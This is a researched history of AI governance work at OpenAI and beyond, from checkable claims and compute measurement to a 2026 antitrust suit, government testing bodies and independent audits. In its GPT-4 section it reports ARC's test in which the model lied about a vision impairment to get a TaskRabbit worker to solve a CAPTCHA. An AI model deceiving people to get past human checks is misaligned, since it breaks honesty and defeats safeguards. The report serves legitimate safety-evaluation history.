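An outsider who hears only that a red team found no problems cannot tell whether the system is safe or the team did not look very hard. Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors could also assess the quality of red teaming, so red teaming and auditing work better together.

Precise compute measurement means counting the computing power a project uses. Developers often published these figures but had no standard way to calculate them. A common measure counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, but an operation on an 8-bit number needs much less hardware than one on a 64-bit number, and projects increasingly mixed the two. Many projects also used several kinds of chip or built on existing models, and it was unclear how to count the computing power used to train those models.

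With better figures, an auditor could compare the computing power an organisation has with the amount it reports using. A large difference might reveal an undisclosed project. Unlike code and models, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can perform only a limited number of operations per second. Relatively few companies run the large data centres that hold much of this hardware. But the unreported computing power might be idle or in use on something harmless, and the amount used to train a system does not show whether the system is safe. Brundage and colleagues wanted a pilot project and did not propose compulsory comprehensive reporting.

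### What checking can do for trust

In the two-company game, these mechanisms can raise *p* by giving each company better evidence of what its rival is doing. They can also lower *c*, since a company gains less from cutting corners if others soon find out. But better evidence can also reduce trust. Brundage and colleagues wanted confidence to match the evidence, and if companies are cutting corners, good audits will reveal it and may end cooperation that depended on their rivals not knowing.

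Narrow claims, such as a score on a safety test, are also much easier to check than the broad ones people care about, such as the claim that a system is safe. Companies that agree to check one another may therefore keep up the work that auditors can measure and cut the rest. Brundage and colleagues recognised this tension between precision and generality, and gave two further reasons why checkable claims would not ensure good behaviour. Nobody may bother to check the claims, because customers often put convenience before their stated values. When a claim proves false, the people it harmed may lack the power to do anything about it. They concluded that regulation would still be necessary.

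Scrutiny can also expose secrets, and giving auditors access to a model creates another way for someone to steal it. One partial solution in 2020 was the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even if an intruder controls the rest. In one experiment that Brundage and colleagues cited, researchers trained a small image-recognition network inside an enclave. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 outside, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. These losses were small, but the experiment used an ordinary processor, and the specialised chips on which developers increasingly trained their largest models had no comparable protection.

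### Antitrust and the lawsuit of 2026

A price war is also a collective action problem, because the companies would earn more if they all kept prices high. But customers benefit from lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving problems of this kind. Askell and colleagues argued that a race to the bottom on safety is different because it hurts the public as well as the companies.

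American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that safety justifies limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already chosen to protect competition. Brundage and colleagues discussed the case in an appendix and warned that courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive conduct. They added that much collaboration is lawful, because judges usually weigh its benefits to consumers against its harms, and sharing know-how can lead to better products. Exchanging research plans is riskier, although companies worried about their rivals would want to see those plans. An auditor who read the plans and reported only whether a company had kept its commitments might avoid some of that risk.

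Brundage and colleagues listed slower progress among the harms that courts might hold against a collaboration. This became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

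Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of subscriptions. They also allege that the coordination began forming earlier, citing a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports that they do not object to companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. The companies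 did not immediately respond to a request for comment on 19 September. The plaintiffs would still have to show that several executives' public support for an essay amounted to an agreement.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Some senators tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to gain protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies'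 request a ruse.

Instead of an exemption, the antitrust agencies could issue clearer guidance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to create safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity in their new guidelines on collaboration, the first since 2000. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether antitrust law should treat a coordinated slowdown for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

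A coordinated slowdown goes further than the cooperation Askell and colleagues proposed, because they expected companies to keep competing on research. Joint safety tests or shared red-teaming methods should be much easier to defend. But the proposed cooperation could overlap with a slowdown, because Askell and colleagues counted willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development. OpenAI also suggested in its summary that companies could develop standards under which they release systems only if they are safe. Customers would then have to wait for any system that failed. If a legislature imposed the standard, companies would not need to agree among themselves, but this would require a law, and the team had hoped that norms could come first.

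## 2021 to 2024: from publication to deployment and regulation, and what followed

By August 2021 Jack Clark and Amanda Askell were working at Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI that former OpenAI staff had founded that year. Miles Brundage, who had written with Askell about cooperation between competing laboratories, stayed at OpenAI and became head of policy research.

### Selling access to models

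OpenAI was also becoming a business. In June 2020 it began offering its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI did not release the parameters of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, so it could choose its customers, monitor their use and revoke their access. The question therefore shifted from what to publish, which the team had asked about GPT-2, to how to deploy a model.

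Brundage and seven colleagues described the method in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI analysed the risks before a launch, began with a small group of users, tested new uses with a few customers, limited how much text each customer could generate, and reviewed incidents afterwards.

OpenAI reported that it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that these caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. This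 is good evidence for the value of learning from use, since the team's research in 2019 had concentrated on whole news stories. But OpenAI could learn only from the misuse it detected, and outsiders could not check its numbers. In 2022 it was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on incidents.

Brundage and colleagues also found that safety work could make a product more appealing to customers. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term safety research. When customers prefer safer products, a company has less to gain from cutting safety work, and a race to the bottom on safety is less likely. But commercial and safety interests can also conflict. More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate, which delays profits, and automated copywriting can suit the customer while filling the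 internet with poor text.

In June 2022 OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which called on developers to prohibit harmful uses and enforce the prohibition, to evaluate models and document their weaknesses, and to publish what they learned about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support. The recommendations were closer to a shared norm than anything that followed GPT-2, because three companies had written them together.

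The norm was also easy to accept, because most of the recommendations described what a careful seller of an API would do anyway, and none required a company to delay a product that a rival was about to launch. Outsiders could check whether a company had published rules for its users, but they could hardly tell whether it had done enough to "minimize unsafe behavior". The companies named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for failing to comply.

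### Red teaming, system cards and the secrecy of GPT-4

Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards. A system card is a published account of a model's risks, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards it added. Both practices put into effect part of the 2020 report on checkable claims. They also spread beyond OpenAI. Guidance from Partnership on AI (2024) recommended external red teaming and limited external releases, though it called limited releases an emerging and less-explored safeguard.

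The card for GPT-4, in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes one such test. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access so it could test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer.

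ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better in some relevant respects. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but launched GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

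OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might intensify competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months, or publicising the model less than GPT-3, would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern. It launched the model in March 2023 without the further delay, saying it had balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a forecast that supported a later launch, but the fear of a race had little effect on its schedule.

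OpenAI disclosed far less about how it had built GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and computing power, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but had not given competition as a reason.

OpenAI's two explanations make its motive hard to judge. With GPT-2 it had cited only misuse, but in 2023 secrecy also protected a product. A company that cared only about its rivals and one that cared only about misuse could both have withheld the same details, so an outsider can infer little from the decision about which concern carried more weight. A case in which the two concerns conflict would be better evidence, such as a company holding back a dangerous model at a loss. An auditor with access to the company's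 deliberations might also be able to tell. OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more details with third parties, who would advise it on weighing the reasons for secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's design. A later survey, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credited the report with setting a precedent by presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. Both assessments are fair, because OpenAI disclosed a good deal about how GPT-4 behaved but almost nothing about how it had made the model.

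### Governments learn to test

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 also weakened a plan that Clark had published after leaving the company. In 2018, Clark had asked Congress to fund long-term measurement of AI. He and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, turned that request into a general proposal for governments, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They argued that AI researchers and companies already produced much of the necessary data, but that governments lacked the staff and systems to use it.

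Their mechanism begins with a question that officials need to answer, such as whether face recognition works equally well for everyone. The government finds a suitable test or pays for a new one, then repeats it as companies update their systems to monitor changes over time. It can use the results to enforce rules, publish rankings, direct research money or notice a risk early. Companies that expect to be ranked publicly have a reason to improve their systems beforehand.

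Face recognition was the best example because parts of the mechanism had already worked. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The project had built on data and methods from NIST, the American standards agency. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, rather than from occasional audits like these.

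They also suggested comparing progress on different tests. Researchers had long used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to measure image recognition. Harder variants contained confusing natural images, or cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores rose quickly on the ordinary photographs but slowly on the variants, officials would know that systems' capability was improving faster than their reliability.

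Whittlestone and Clark saw that a government might set up a measurement office whose results never reached the people making decisions, so they recommended small pilot projects, each for officials with a definite need. A more serious weakness of their plan was that governments were not to seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. This made the plan cheaper and less threatening to industry, but it meant governments would see a model only once it was on sale. For earlier warning, they suggested using research papers to estimate how much computing power developers were using, but OpenAI left that figure out of its report on GPT-4 nineteen months later.

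By 2026 government testers could see more than customers could. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate advanced models, sometimes before release. Their work resembles what Clark had asked for, but this does not show that Clark's proposals led to either body. OpenAI (2026) reported in its policy agenda that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both, and asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

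A requirement would matter because testers who rely on voluntary cooperation depend on what developers choose to show them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warned that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It called for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for protection of employees who report problems. It also noted that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so better access alone would not give governments the measurements Clark wanted.

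### From voluntary norms to state power

In 2018, Clark wanted developers to agree on norms first and legislators to use them later. By 2023, some of OpenAI's policy researchers were helping to argue for earlier state intervention. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to provide enough protection. Four of the paper's 24 authors had OpenAI affiliations (Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield), and a fifth, Yonadav Shavit, worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Authorship did not commit any of them, or OpenAI, to every claim in the paper.

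The paper dealt with frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating them. Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people can use it. Models can also spread quickly, through publication or theft, to people who remove the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore argued that governments needed a way to set safety standards, enough information about what developers were doing, and the power to enforce the standards, perhaps through licences.

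Clark had argued that traditional controls would not work because AI spreads so quickly. Anderljung and colleagues saw the same speed as a reason to act before a model is released, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The two positions are compatible if only a few developers can build the most dangerous models, since a government can then regulate those developers before the technology reaches everyone else.

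This leaves the problem of deciding which models to cover. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law, and suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power. They also warned against stifling innovation. Licences would probably burden a newcomer more than an established company such as OpenAI, which gives readers a reason to be wary of the proposal. Brundage later wrote that people are right to question industry's policy ideas because of its financial conflicts of interest.

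*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained how a state might enforce such rules. Five of its 19 authors were at OpenAI: Girish Sastry, Brundage, O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. Hadfield, another author, no longer listed an OpenAI affiliation. The paper mainly argued that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. The 2020 report had already noted that inspectors can count chips. Sastry and colleagues added that large training projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A seller can also refuse to supply chips, and only a few companies can make them.

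A government could use these properties to learn who is training large models, steer chips towards beneficial projects, or stop a dangerous one. Possible measures included an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and a requirement that several parties agree before a risky training run can proceed. The authors disagreed considerably about which of these were desirable. They warned that such powers could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate too much power, so they wanted to exempt small-scale computing.

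The approach could also become less effective over time. Better algorithms produce the same capability with less computing power, and a small specialised model may be dangerous without reaching a threshold. By October 2024 Brundage saw that AI companies had learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, and that public research on the policy implications had barely begun. A regulator who measures only the computing power used in training would miss this source of capability.

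### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage's last role at OpenAI was senior adviser for AGI readiness, which meant advising its executives and board on how well OpenAI and the world were preparing for increasingly capable AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team. Its economic researchers moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest joined various teams, and some projects went to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building.

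Brundage said he left partly because OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he found it hard to write about every topic he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but felt they had "become too much". OpenAI had written in its Charter that it expected sharing policy research to become more important, but Brundage had found it harder to do. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he had to say about the company's own gaps.

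Brundage judged that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this. They and the world might still be ready when the time came, depending on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. His judgement carries weight because he had seen OpenAI from the inside, but he named no specific failings that an outsider could check.

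Brundage had also changed his mind about forecasting. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, that predicting when AI would reach certain abilities might not be the best use of their time, because many sensible policies would be the same whatever the date. By 2024 he believed that most policymakers would not act unless they thought the matter urgent, so someone had to give them credible evidence that it was. The team's early strategy had largely left out this step. Clark had expected officials who understood AI to make better policy, but Brundage now thought they might understand it and still delay.

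When he left, Brundage called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and praised its growing investment in safety culture and recent additions to its board. OpenAI offered his next venture money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review the venture's publications. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise the venture's independence or appear to.

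### Where the aims stood in December 2026

Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the assist pledge, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. Altman did write that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That statement covers more situations than the pledge, which applied only when another project was ahead. But it commits OpenAI to less, because it doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or require the company to give up its own project. OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the pledge, since the Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June 2026.

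OpenAI has moved close to the 2023 paper's position on regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company argued that AI now demanded "more than voluntary commitments". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress in September for mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories building the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to create a process for approving independent safety assessors and one to regulate AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities and did not mention the policy team's work. He expected states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national law.

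Brundage has continued working on checkable claims outside OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants every leading AI developer to undergo effective outside audits. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch coincided with a paper by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes an interview in which Brundage recalled learning at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms in this area themselves.

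In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traced the institute's purpose to the team's earlier work on the problem of companies that cut corners to get ahead, and to the 2020 report's proposal for third-party auditing. Hadfield is an adviser. In the audits AVERI envisions, outsiders with secure access to a company's confidential information verify its safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against standards. AVERI develops standards and tools, including a method for rating the quality of a company's internal tests without revealing their contents. It plans to run pilot audits but not to become a large auditing firm.

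It also wants to examine whole companies, not only their models, because a test of one model soon goes out of date, while a company's habits affect every model it builds. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for this in *Scaling Laws*, along with the weaknesses of the new safety laws in California and New York.

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September. There is no evidence that the 2020 report or AVERI led to the deadline.

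Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the commitment remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. At AVERI's launch, Brundage had warned against auditors who produce large numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and turn a profit. A company could meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract that gives the auditor little access. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist.
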